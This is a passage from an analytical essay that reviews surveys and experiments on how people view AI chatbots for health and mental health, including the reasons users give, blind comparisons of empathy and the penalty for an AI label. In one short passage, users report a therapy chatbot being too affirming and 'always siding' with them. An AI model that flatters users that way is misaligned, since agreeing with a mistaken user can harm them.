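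Agree-or-disagree statements have a different weakness, which is that some people agree with almost anything. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. BetterHelp's 74% came from a statement against AI, and a statement favoring AI might well have drawn agreement from more than the remaining 26%. A common remedy is to include statements that point both ways, so that researchers can spot people who agree with everything by their contradictory answers.

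Pew often avoids the problem by asking people to choose between two statements. In June 2026, 63% said that the statement that they would like more say over AI in their health care came closer to their view than the statement that they were comfortable with the say they had. But a person can be reasonably comfortable with the say they have and still like the idea of more, so the two statements aren't opposites.

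Question order may also have raised that 63%. Just before that question, Pew asked how much say people thought they had over whether their provider uses AI, and 54% answered little or none. People who have just said they have no control over something are more likely to say they want some. To measure the effect, Pew would have had to reverse the order of the two questions for half the sample.

The 2022 survey showed half of the respondents the skin cancer questions before the chatbot questions and the other half the reverse, so that neither subject always came second. It also reversed the scales at random, with "very comfortable" at the top for some people and "very uncomfortable" for others, because people answering on a screen tend to favour options near the top. Order can still affect each person's answers, but randomising makes these effects roughly cancel out in the total. Reports on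 smaller company polls seldom mention whether the pollster randomised in this way.

### Experiments that vary the scenario

Researchers can test how a detail of a scenario affects people's answers by writing versions that differ only in that detail. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, did this with 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Participants imagined visiting a health centre after being ill for some time without knowing why. They read 12 short descriptions of the visit, in which they dealt with a human doctor, a doctor supported by AI or an AI system alone, in cardiology, orthopaedics, dermatology or psychiatry. The symptoms stayed the same within each speciality. After each description, participants rated their trust, distrust, satisfaction, sense of lost privacy, willingness to disclose information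 and intention to follow the advice.

People trusted the human doctor most, the doctor with AI second and AI alone least. Who treated the patient accounted for 44% of the variation in trust, excluding differences in how trusting people are in general, which is a very large effect for this kind of study. Psychiatry stood out from the other specialities mainly when a doctor worked with AI. The speciality mattered less when either worked alone.

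This ranking reverses the one in cancer care, where patients tended to rank a doctor with AI above a doctor alone. Wording may be part of the reason. Participants rated statements about a "physician who is supported by the chatbot", which sounds less impressive than a physician who uses AI to examine a scan, especially in 2022, when the team collected its data and most people knew chatbots from customer service. The cancer patients also had a diagnosis, while the participants in this study came from a market research company's panel, and 60% of them called themselves chronically ill.

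The design demanded a lot of attention from participants. They responded to 25 statements about each of 12 descriptions, which made 300 answers, plus 27 more about personality and attitudes to technology. The median participant finished in 29 minutes, or about five seconds per answer, including the time spent reading the descriptions. Participants also saw every combination, so they could easily work out that the study was about humans and machines, which may have led them to rate the two more differently. Random order spread the fatigue evenly over the 12 scenarios, so the ranking is probably sound, but the gaps between ratings could be exaggerated.

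Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, collected 2,675 responses from Americans. Each person read one version of a story about a patient with suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea, then chose between a clinic that diagnoses with AI and a human specialist. The researchers randomly varied eight details of the story, each with two versions, which makes 256 possible stories. Only about ten people read each story, but the analysis uses the whole sample to test each detail, comparing the half who read one version with the half who read the other. The remaining details average out.

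After weighting to match the US population, 47.1% of respondents chose the AI clinic and 52.9% the human specialist. When the family doctor said the AI had proved more accurate, the odds of choosing it were 1.48 times as high, enough to raise a 45% share to about 55%. When the doctor nudged respondents towards AI as the established choice, the odds were 1.25 times as high. Disease severity made no significant difference.

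That last result fits poorly with the polls in which people resist AI more as the stakes rise. Leukaemia is far more dangerous than sleep apnoea, but doctors diagnose both with tests. The uses that people resist most in the polls, such as emotional support, depend on conversation. Pollsters who contrast "high-stakes" with "routine" tasks may partly be measuring how much talking a task involves. The experiment predates most people's experience of ChatGPT, and its 47% is for a clinic to which a family doctor refers the patient, which is very different from a chatbot on a phone.

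Translation can change a finding after the survey is over. Lukas (2024), in *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, surveyed 444 members of the public and 351 mental health specialists in Germany. In the thesis's English abstract, the public uses AI "to combat grief" and is "more open" to using it in combination with specialists. The German abstract uses the word *Kummer*, which covers sorrows and worries in general, and describes the public as open, rather than "more open", to the combination. An English reader could conclude that bereaved Germans turn to chatbots and that the public prefers supervised AI to AI alone, but the German abstract supports neither conclusion.

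### What imaginary choices leave out

Everyone in these experiments chose between imaginary clinics. They paid nothing, waited for no appointment and could not be harmed by a wrong diagnosis. They also had no regular doctor in the scenario, although many real patients have seen the same doctor for years.

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Economists have measured it mostly by asking one group what they would pay for something and making another group actually pay. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 28 such studies and found that the median stated amount was 35% higher than the actual payment. In some studies it was many times higher.

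The bias may not run the same way for chatbots. People overstate what they would pay partly because they don't have to keep a promise made to a researcher, and respondents can likewise say they would try an AI clinic without ever having to go. But a general-purpose chatbot costs little or nothing, so people who reject the idea in a survey can easily open one when they are worried late at night. Some may also be embarrassed to admit that they would rather type to a machine than talk to a person, which would make the reported preference for chatbots too low.

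Stated intentions to follow advice are even harder to take at face value. Riedl and colleagues had participants rate the statement "I will follow the chatbot's suggestions exactly", with matching versions for the physician. The participants had received no suggestions to follow, and patients often fail to take medicines prescribed by a doctor they trust.

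## The reasons people give: availability, cost, patience and not being judged

Pollsters can ask people who have already consulted a chatbot about their health why they did it, without asking them to imagine the situation. Gallup, working with West Health, a non-profit that aims to lower health care costs, offered twelve possible reasons to people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days. KFF offered seven to the 458 respondents who had done so in the past year, and asked whether each was a major or minor reason. Pew listed eight. Kikuchi and colleagues reported answers as shares of all adults.

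Pew's percentages look far lower than the others because they are shares of all adults rather than of chatbot users. Since 34% of adults use a chatbot for at least one of the eight reasons, the 28% who cite speed make up about 82% of those users (0.28/0.34). The last column below converts each reason's percentage in this way.

| Reason | West Health and Gallup, recent users | KFF, past-year users, "major reason" only | Pew, all adults | Pew, users only |
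|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 71% wanted answers quickly | 65% wanted quick or immediate information | 28% | 82% |
| Cost | 27% didn't want to pay for a visit; 14% could not | 19% could not afford a provider | 22% wanted information at little or no cost | 65% |
| Access | 21% had no time to make an appointment; 16% could not access a provider | 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | Not asked | Not asked |
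| Embarrassment or privacy | 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person | 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately | 18% wanted information they were uncomfortable talking about | 53% |

Two of the figures in the bottom row are 18%, but Pew's is a share of all adults, while Gallup's is a share of recent users. Only a quarter of the adults in Gallup's poll had used AI for health at all, so its 18% amounts to less than 5% of all adults.

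### Speed and hours

Speed was the top reason in all three polls. But "I wanted answers quickly" could come from someone whose doctor would have called back that afternoon or from someone on a waiting list. West Health's finding that 42% wanted help outside normal business hours is more informative, because the human alternative at those hours is often an emergency department or nothing.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dialoguing with algorithms*, interviewed 16 people aged 64 to 78 in an eastern Chinese city, all with at least two chronic illnesses. One man had palpitations after eleven at night and suspected his new blood pressure drug. His son was asleep and the hospital was far away, so he asked an AI, which listed possible causes and suggested he monitor his blood pressure. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental disorders, one participant faced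 a four-month wait for care and found that ChatGPT would answer at 2 a.m.

Availability is also the most common reason people give for using AI for emotional support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public who used chatbots this way, and 70% chose constant availability. Among the mental health users in the study by Rousmaniere and colleagues, 90% cited accessibility. George Mason University's *New survey explores the promise and peril of using AI* (2025) also lists round-the-clock availability as a benefit. However, 54% of its respondents said they used AI for stress, anxiety or similar needs, more than three times KFF's figure for mental health, so the sample may have overrepresented enthusiasts.

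Speed may also set chatbots apart from other informal sources. In a May 2026 KFF survey, 35% of people who used social media for health called immediate information or support a major reason, compared with 65% of AI users a few months earlier. The two groups were about equally likely to cite trouble with cost or access as a major reason.

### Cost and access

The share of users who cite cost is 14%, 19%, 27% or 65%, depending on the poll. Pew's 65% is the share attracted by free or cheap information, which can include people with excellent insurance. The 14% and 19% are people who could not pay. The 27% are people who did not want to pay for a visit. Some of them may also be among the 14% who could not, so between 27% and 41% of recent users in that poll mentioned money.

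Poorer users are much more likely to turn to AI because they cannot pay for care. In West Health's poll, 32% of users earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. KFF's figure was also 32%, but it covers users with household incomes under $40,000 and counts only those who called cost a major reason.

Access varies with age as well as income. KFF found that 38% of users under 30 named having no regular provider, or no available appointment, as a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Some of the young users are uninsured. Others have probably never needed a regular doctor, rather than being unable to find one.

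Cost can't explain most health use of chatbots, though, because upper-income adults, who are best able to pay a doctor, use them most.

### Embarrassment, judgment and feeling dismissed

Of recent users, 21% told Gallup that a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. This is one of the few listed reasons that concern how clinicians behave rather than price or waiting times. In the interview study *It happened to be the perfect thing*, many people had turned to generative AI for their mental health because therapy cost too much or was unavailable, but others, similarly, had found that therapy didn't give them the help they wanted.

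*Survey Reveals More Than 1 in 3 People Use AI Chatbots* (2026), from Cognitive FX, a Utah clinic that treats lasting symptoms after a concussion, reports that 35.25% of respondents gave fear of judgment or social stigma as their main reason for choosing a chatbot over a professional. The clinic's summary presents this figure as a share of "Americans", though the survey covered 400 people aged 18 to 45, mainly with household incomes below $50,000, all of whom had used a chatbot for mental health support.

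The clinic concluded that social barriers, "not logistical ones", were pushing people towards AI. Its figures don't support that. Affordability came second with 32% and long waits third with 22.5%, and EMARKETER's *Gen Z and millennials turn to AI chatbots* gives the remaining answer, lack of access, as 10%. Together, the three practical reasons account for nearly 65%. Fear of judgment came first because the clinic split the practical obstacles three ways and left the social one whole. Its lead over affordability is also small. Even in a random sample of 400, the margin of error on the difference between the two shares would be

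1.96 × √((0.3525 + 0.32 − 0.0325²)/400) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 points, and the lead is just over 3.

*Survey Shows Widespread Use of Apps and Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Kwon, Draper and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,000 registered voters by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington policy organisation, and the polling firm Public Opinion Strategies. Sixty-eight percent were more comfortable with a digital mental health tool than with talking to somebody face to face, 53% found digital tools more affordable, and only 7% used them because they couldn't find a therapist.

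TechTarget's *Comfort, affordability top drivers of digital mental health tool use* gives the 68% as a share of "survey respondents", but Becker's Behavioral Health's *3 in 10 adults turn to digital mental health tools* gives it as a share of users, who made up about 30% of the sample. That is roughly 300 people, and 68% of them is about a fifth of the voters polled. Not all of these users were talking to an AI. Sixty percent had used an app made for mental health and 46% a general-purpose chatbot, so more than half had not used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Mood-tracking apps don't judge people either, so the poll can't show whether users were drawn to AI or to being alone with a phone.

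Companies that sell human therapy claim the opposite about judgment. Thriveworks, reporting on a poll of 2,000 American adults in March 2026, wrote that what actually helps is a person who listens without judgment. BetterHelp wrote that people prefer AI for affordability and availability but therapists for discretion.

Some participants in academic studies have also found it easier to confide in a machine. In *A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot*, men who have sex with men and transgender women in South Africa valued the chatbot's privacy and anonymity, though most saw it as an addition to in-person services. In the Belgian survey, 38% of the general sample and 47% of a separate group of 73 psychology students said it was easier to talk to a chatbot than to a real person.

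Often that "real person" isn't a clinician. A participant in *A Conditional Companion* talked to ChatGPT to avoid burdening a man with their mental health. When Cognitive FX asked where people turned first with a mental health problem, 44% said a chatbot, 33% friends or family and 22% a doctor. Many of these users are mainly choosing between a chatbot and a friend, and preferring the chatbot to a friend doesn't show that they prefer it to a therapist.

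### The Slingshot AI study

The most detailed attempt to measure what shame contributes is *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of users of Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Two of the four researchers are employees of the company, which also supported a third's research. The researchers invited users by email and entered participants in a $500 lottery. Of the 1,261 people who completed the survey, the study covers the 395 who wrote something about barriers to therapy that the researchers could classify.

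Two coders marked whether each answer mentioned shame or stigma (74 people), poor access (69) or cost (96). Participants also rated how much they believed Ash could help them, from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 3.95. After adjusting for age, gender and comfort with discussing mental health, the researchers found that people who mentioned shame or stigma rated Ash 0.45 points higher than those who didn't, and people who mentioned poor access rated it 0.31 points higher. Mentioning cost made no clear difference, perhaps because Ash was free at the time.

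Shame was linked to higher ratings only among people who had already seen a mental health professional. In that group, the average rating was 4.46 for those who mentioned shame and 3.82 for the rest. Among people who had never seen one, both averages were 3.96. Stamatis and colleagues suggest that shame can persist after someone starts therapy, and that AI offers these people a safer place to disclose things.

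A simpler explanation is that the two groups were asked different questions. The researchers asked people who had never seen a mental health professional why they hadn't, and asked the others for any further thoughts about their experience with such professionals. Someone who answers the second question by describing feeling judged is complaining about a particular therapist, so it is not surprising if they also think well of the alternative. The gap may therefore reflect bad experiences of therapy as much as shame, and the higher figure comes from only 46 people.

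Slingshot AI's usage records show a different pattern from the ratings. People who mentioned cost had 70% more sessions with Ash than those who didn't, and people who mentioned poor access had 64% more. People who mentioned shame rated Ash more highly but had about 20% fewer sessions, though that gap in sessions could be due to chance. A small reason for caution about the data is that the paper's main table counts 248 women among the 395 participants, while its supplement counts 248 men.

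### Patience

People often mention patience as an attraction of chatbots, but there is little survey evidence for it. Patience was not among the reasons respondents could choose from in surveys by Gallup (twelve reasons), KFF (seven), Pew (eight) or Cognitive FX (four).

The Belgian survey comes closest to measuring patience because respondents could write in their own reasons. Bernaerts and colleagues sorted 12 of the general sample's comments into a category they translate as "compliance and docility", giving "never judge" and "they are kind" as examples. Neither is quite patience, which means putting up with slow, confused or repeated questions without irritation. A polite assistant can still cut a conversation short. Blind comparisons can test whether people also find AI answers warmer when they don't know who wrote them.

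There is better evidence that people value unlimited time. One woman in Lin's study said specialists used to dismiss her in five minutes, leaving her too nervous to remember her questions. She now works through them with an AI before appointments. The hip patients in Berlin asked far more questions when a chatbot supplied the answers, which is also consistent with valuing unlimited time, although a doctor was still in the room.

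Impatience does come up in the interviews that Lin and colleagues conducted, but as a result of using AI rather than a reason for using it. One man's community doctor became impatient when he brought up an examination that an AI had recommended. A woman's granddaughter lost patience while teaching her to use the software. Users need patience too. The man whose doctor became impatient speaks with a local accent, and when he asked the AI how to take aspirin, it mistook the word for "amoxicillin".

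Patience is hard to separate from agreement, since a listener who never objects can seem very patient. Among the 42 Ash users who criticised the product, 8 said it didn't challenge their beliefs or offer new perspectives, and 5 found it too positive or affirming. One, whose husband had used it for the same issue, said that AI "always sides with the person using the app". When people say a chatbot doesn't judge them, some of what they describe may be agreement, which can be dangerous when the user is wrong. To tell the two apart, a pollster would have to ask how the chatbot responded when the user was mistaken.

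### What a list of reasons leaves out

Respondents can pick only the reasons a survey lists, unless it lets them write in others. In Gallup's poll, 67% said they were curious about what AI would say, but KFF and Pew didn't offer curiosity as an option. In the Belgian general sample, 38% said they used AI for mental health because they used it for everything. This kind of habit is probably important elsewhere too, but few pollsters include it. The Belgian list also included feeling well supported by the chatbot, which 52% chose. A poll that listed only obstacles to seeing a doctor, as Cognitive FX's did, would have recorded these people under whichever obstacle came closest.

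The results also depend on whether a poll asks about related reasons separately or together. When KFF asked AI users about cost and lack of a provider separately, 19% cited cost and 18% cited lack of a provider. Its social media poll combined the two in one item, which 17% called a major reason. The share of AI users who gave at least one of the two reasons could be anywhere from 19%, if everyone who cited lack of a provider also cited cost, to 37%, if nobody cited both.

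Percentages also depend on how many reasons each person may give. In the study by Rousmaniere and colleagues, users could name several reasons, and 70% named affordability. In Cognitive FX's survey, users had to name one, and 32% chose affordability. The first figure counts everyone who cares about cost, and the second only those who care about it most. Nearly all the users in Pew's survey gave more than one reason, so a list of single "primary" reasons would misdescribe most of them.

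KFF divides reasons into major and minor, which is a useful compromise but lets headline writers choose between two numbers. Eighteen percent of AI users said a major reason was that they thought the information was as reliable as a provider's, and 65% called this a major or minor reason. In its social media poll, KFF (2026) also randomized the order of the reasons so that none always had the advantage of coming first.

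Polls of users have no comparison group. If 18% of people who use AI for health were too embarrassed to talk to a person, and 18% of people who don't use it were equally embarrassed, embarrassment could be a sincere reason but wouldn't explain who uses AI. People also have reasons for not using it. When Rousmaniere's team asked about not using AI for mental health, 42% cited doubts about its effectiveness and 40% a preference for human interaction. (Sentio, which trains therapists and runs a low-fee counselling centre, funded that survey.) Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% of British adults would not consider using AI for this purpose in future.

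People also come up with reasons for a habit after they have formed it. Someone who first opened ChatGPT to write a cover letter and later typed in a worry may say they wanted privacy or couldn't afford therapy. Both reasons may be true even if neither influenced the decision. The Ash records show that the reasons people mention don't always correspond to how much they use a product.

### Preferring AI, or having no alternative

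Someone who finds a chatbot easier to confide in may prefer it to a therapist they could have seen, but someone who could not pay for a visit had no choice to make. Speed is harder to classify as a reason, because it depends on what else was available at the time.

Most users don't say they lacked an alternative. In the Gallup and KFF polls, 14% to 19% said they could not reach or afford a provider, though the share approaches a third among the poorest users. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports that 74% of 353 people who had used AI for emotional support would have someone else to talk to without it, and 17% would not. But 53% meant friends and family, and only 22% regularly saw a professional, so many could have someone to talk to and still lack a therapist. In Belgium, four people in the general sample wrote that they had no alternative.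 More would surely have chosen that answer if it had been listed, but over three quarters of the sample were or had been in treatment, so most had found a professional at least once.

For physical health, the most common reasons people give for using AI don't show that they prefer it to doctors either. In Gallup's poll, 59% of recent users did research with AI before seeing a doctor and 56% did so afterwards, to prepare for an appointment or make sense of one. West Health adds that most still prefer a provider for sensitive conversations, where embarrassment should make AI more appealing.

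The strongest evidence that some people really prefer chatbots comes from mental health, where some people who have had therapy still find a chatbot easier to talk to. But they are comparing a free chatbot that answers at once with a therapist who charges and has a waiting list. None of the surveys included a question about whether these users would still choose the chatbot if a therapist could see them that night for free.

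## Blind comparisons and the effect of the label

When a pollster asks about an AI therapist, or a researcher describes an AI-only clinic and a doctor-only one, people react to the idea of AI and to whatever they imagine it would tell them. A blind comparison removes the reaction to the idea of AI, because readers judge answers without knowing which ones an AI wrote. To measure the effect of the label, researchers tell other groups of readers who wrote each answer, sometimes falsely.

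Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used this design on relationship advice. They took 50 pieces of advice that people had written to a friend facing a break-up and 50 that GPT-4 had written for the same task. In their first experiment, 641 people each rated five texts. Some were told that humans had written all five, some that an AI had, and some were told nothing about the author. The table shows how strongly they agreed, on average, that they would be satisfied with the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5.

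| Who really wrote it | Label "human" | No label | Label "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Under the same label, GPT-4's advice scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human advice. Labeling the same text as AI-written lowered its score by 0.12 points if a human wrote it and by 0.22 if GPT-4 did. GPT-4's advice with the AI label (3.91) therefore still scored higher than human advice without it (3.64).

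### Answers judged blind

In the best-known blind comparison in medicine, published in 2023, Ayers and colleagues collected 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Health professionals who didn't know the source preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of their evaluations. They judged 45.1% of its answers empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'. Because the judges were health professionals, the study didn't measure patients' preferences, though people still cite it as evidence that patients prefer chatbots. The chatbot's answers also averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, which left the doctors little room to express sympathy.

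Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten such studies, including that one, in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. In five of six direct comparisons with physicians, raters found the AI's answers more empathetic. The team could pool four studies that used different scales by dividing each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. On average, the AI's answers scored 1.02 standard deviations higher. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen physician's answer about 76% of the time.

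Results varied widely around that average. For questions about inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT and gastroenterologists scored almost the same on empathy (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5). For questions from autistic patients in China, evaluators found ChatGPT more empathetic but the physicians more useful, and 46.9% preferred the physicians' answers against 34.9% for ChatGPT's. The review's search ended in March 2025, so most of the studies tested older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises an earlier review that found 15 comparisons. The 13 that could be pooled also favoured AI on empathy.

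In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) showed 275 members of the Australian public part of a simulated consultation about a grandmother with dementia. Participants then read two short summaries of the kind a patient might receive, one by GPT-4 and one by a practising GP. The AI's summary was the one 70.9% would rather receive, and 61.8% found it more empathetic. Only 53.8% correctly identified it as the AI's, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

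For a random sample of 275, the margin of error on 70.9% would be about five points, but that accounts only for differences between people. Everyone judged the same two summaries, and the GP's was weak. The GP misspelled the granddaughter's name, dropped a word, and gave details, such as her age, that the excerpt on the page didn't contain. Another GP might have written a better summary. The result shows that people can prefer an AI's summary without recognising it, but it is weak evidence of how often they would.

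Participants were also poor judges of their own reactions. In the same survey, 42.2% agreed that suspecting a summary was AI-generated would lower their trust in it. Yet most of those who correctly suspected which summary was the AI's still rated it as more empathetic and better at describing the key issues.

### Preferring an answer and preferring a carer

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few blind studies that also asked people whom they would want to look after them. The researchers took 90 real questions from a public message board where licensed therapists reply, and paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The 150 members of the public who rated the answers were told only that they were rating different answers to mental health questions. They rated the AI answers higher for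 clarity, support, respect and overall liking, and a group of 23 licensed therapists mostly did the same.

The researchers then asked the public where they would rather go for help with a mental health question. About 76% preferred a human therapist, 16% had no preference, and 9% leaned towards a chatbot, though nobody strongly preferred one. More than 40% said they were likely to use a chatbot for such questions, so a good part of the group preferred a therapist but would still use a chatbot. The therapists were warier, and only about a quarter would recommend a chatbot to patients even for general information. 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy.

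These answers are consistent with the ratings. Raters judge a few paragraphs, while someone choosing a therapist is also choosing a person who will remember last month's session and notice when a patient goes quiet. The therapists in the study lacked those advantages because they were answering strangers on a message board. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings have limited application to therapy itself. High ratings also don't show that the advice was right.

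Some evidence suggests that the AI's lead shrinks when an exchange goes beyond one reply. In the study of inflammatory bowel disease, raters also read excerpts from back-and-forth consultations, and in these they rated ChatGPT less empathetic than the physicians and worse overall. The researchers suggested that it may miss emotional cues from one turn to the next. Newer models may do better, but none of the ten studies that Richter and colleagues reviewed followed patients over time, and a course of treatment lasts weeks or months.

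### What the label costs

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of the label on medical messages at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* reports the results. In late 2023, they surveyed a volunteer committee made up almost entirely of Duke patients, and 1,455 of 2,511 members responded. Participants read an imagined message to a clinician about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan, then a reply written by a physician team or GPT-3.5. A note attributed the reply to a human or to AI, or there was no note. Each person was sent three of the 18 resulting versions.

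Whatever the note said, the AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for people felt. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label, and by 0.09 compared with no label. The researchers found no sign that the penalty depended on who had really written the reply, so the two effects can simply be added. An AI reply that is honestly labelled should score about

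0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17

points above a human reply that is honestly labelled. In the sample as a whole, 82% were satisfied with replies labelled human and 78% with replies labelled AI.

The penalty can be larger when people share something of their own. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and received a reply. An AI had written all the replies, but some participants believed a person had. Those participants found the reply more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. They valued it less if they suspected the person had used AI to help. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot's was available immediately.

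Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies at Stanford with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the 272 people left after exclusions, those who believed another participant had written the reply rated its empathy 9.15 out of 10, and those who believed an AI had written it rated it 8.46. That gap is 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. If ratings follow a bell curve, as assumed before, the original gap means that a randomly chosen person told "human" would give a higher rating than one told "AI" about 60% of the time. Zhao's sample is too small to show that the effect has grown, but the effect evidently hadn't disappeared by the end of 2025.

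Festor and colleagues present their 2026 experiments as a challenge to this work, because they found no significant label effect in the first and only a partial one in the second. The challenge looks weaker given their own results. The first experiment measured four qualities for two kinds of author, and in all eight comparisons the average was lower under the AI label. They excluded nearly a third of participants because they couldn't recall what they had been told about the author, so many of the rest may have paid it little attention. The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page beside an icon, and there the AI label lowered ratings by 0.31 points for overall quality and 0.33 for emotional empathy, the sense that the writer shares the reader's feelings.

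The team also counted a result only if chance alone would produce it less than 1% of the time. At the more usual 5%, they would have counted an effect of the label on overall quality in the first experiment and on all four qualities in the second. Their results therefore favor a small label effect over none.

Festor's participants were reading advice meant for somebody else, which may also have softened the effect, since onlookers have little reason to care whether anyone was thinking of them. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, also used onlookers, 556 of them over four experiments. These readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and the AI kept its lead over human writers when the researchers revealed who had written what.

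### Choosing a person and rating the AI higher

In most of these experiments the researchers decided whose reply each person got, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose. In their first three studies participants imagined a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and picked a card from one of two decks accurately marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In the fourth study participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each.

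| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 from an online panel | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 undergraduates | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 undergraduates | Crisis responders and highly rated members of the public | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 from an online panel | Strangers from an online panel | 58.4% | 0.26 |

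In every study, people rated the AI's replies higher but chose the human more often. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review article, describes the same pattern across the wider literature. The table also shows that when the human replies were good, the AI's lead in ratings fell to about a fifth of what it had been, and the share of people choosing the human was highest.

A share of 57% or 58% is a mild preference. Some people probably tried both decks out of curiosity over the 20 rounds, which would pull the average towards 50%. About a quarter of the people in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time.

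Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, got the opposite result. Across three studies, 63% to 76% of participants chose to share an emotional experience with an AI rather than a human. The human was another participant, a stranger to them, and in two of the studies the conversation was a live five-minute text chat. Those who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgmental. In another survey by Shi and colleagues, where the human wasn't described as a stranger, more people preferred to talk to a human about personal matters. A preference percentage is hard to use unless we know whether the human is, for example, a relative, a therapist or a stranger.

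In the two live studies, the researchers then assigned people a partner at random, whatever they had chosen, and told them whether it was an AI or a human. The AI got better ratings than the human for empathy and enjoyment only from people who had asked for an AI. People who had wanted a human but got the AI rated it about the same as others rated a human, although they were somewhat more satisfied. By an automated measure, the AI's messages were equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference in ratings presumably came from whether people had got the partner they wanted.

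### Prejudice or a reasonable preference

One explanation of the label effect is prejudice against machines as authors, since readers rate identical words lower when they believe a machine wrote them. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical article, takes a similar position. It argues that valuing only human empathy rests on an assumption that only human activities are valuable to humans, and that such attitudes can change. People who distrust psychologists may avoid therapy that would help them, but their distrust doesn't make the therapy worthless.

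The other explanation is that the label gives readers relevant information. "I'm so sorry, I've been thinking about you" is true or false depending on who writes it. From a nurse, it means that someone spent time thinking about the patient. If an AI has no feelings, the same sentence from it is at best a polite phrase, and a reader who rates it as less caring is not mistaken. The article on calibrating trust makes a related distinction between suitable wording and accountable care. A doctor who writes "call me if it gets worse" has taken on a duty, and someone is accountable if the call goes unanswered.

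Prejudice against machines should lower ratings of almost anything labelled as AI-written, while a wish for human care should matter most where care is the point. On political messages, the label seems to do little. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved readers' views by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw an AI label moved about one point less than those who saw a human label, a difference that chance could easily explain, though nearly all of them believed the label. Rubin and colleagues found that replies emphasising shared feeling and care drove the label's effect. In Zhao's replication, the label clearly lowered ratings for sharing feelings and wanting to help, but not for understanding feelings. These results favour a wish for human care as the explanation.

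The Duke results don't fit this explanation so well. If patients mainly want a person to care about them, the AI label should lower ratings more for a message about a possible cancer than for one about a refill. Cavalier and colleagues expected this difference but didn't find it, though they note that their sample may have been too small. Festor and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Reis and colleagues, in which people were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed that AI had even partly produced it. That looks more like general distrust of AI, which may or may not be reasonable, depending on how good the AI is.

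Both are probably at work, in proportions that differ between people. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for stress, one participant was uncomfortable with "the fact that it was not a real person", while another found its message "kind" despite knowing it was automated. The effect in Duke's messages was 0.13 points out of 5, which suggests that neither motive is strong in routine medical correspondence.

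If the second explanation is even partly right, it creates a problem for hospitals that use AI drafts. Patients rate a message higher when they think their clinician wrote it, so a clinician who signs an unread draft gets the higher rating without having written or even read the message. Cavalier and colleagues argue that health systems should tell patients about AI even though satisfaction drops a little. Participants ranked five ways of doing so, and their favourite, now in use at Duke, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That sentence still names the doctor as the author, which is accurate only if the doctor did much more than send the message. In the Australian survey, 88% said they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed an AI summary before they saw it.

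## What people do: use in place of care, and how use changes preference

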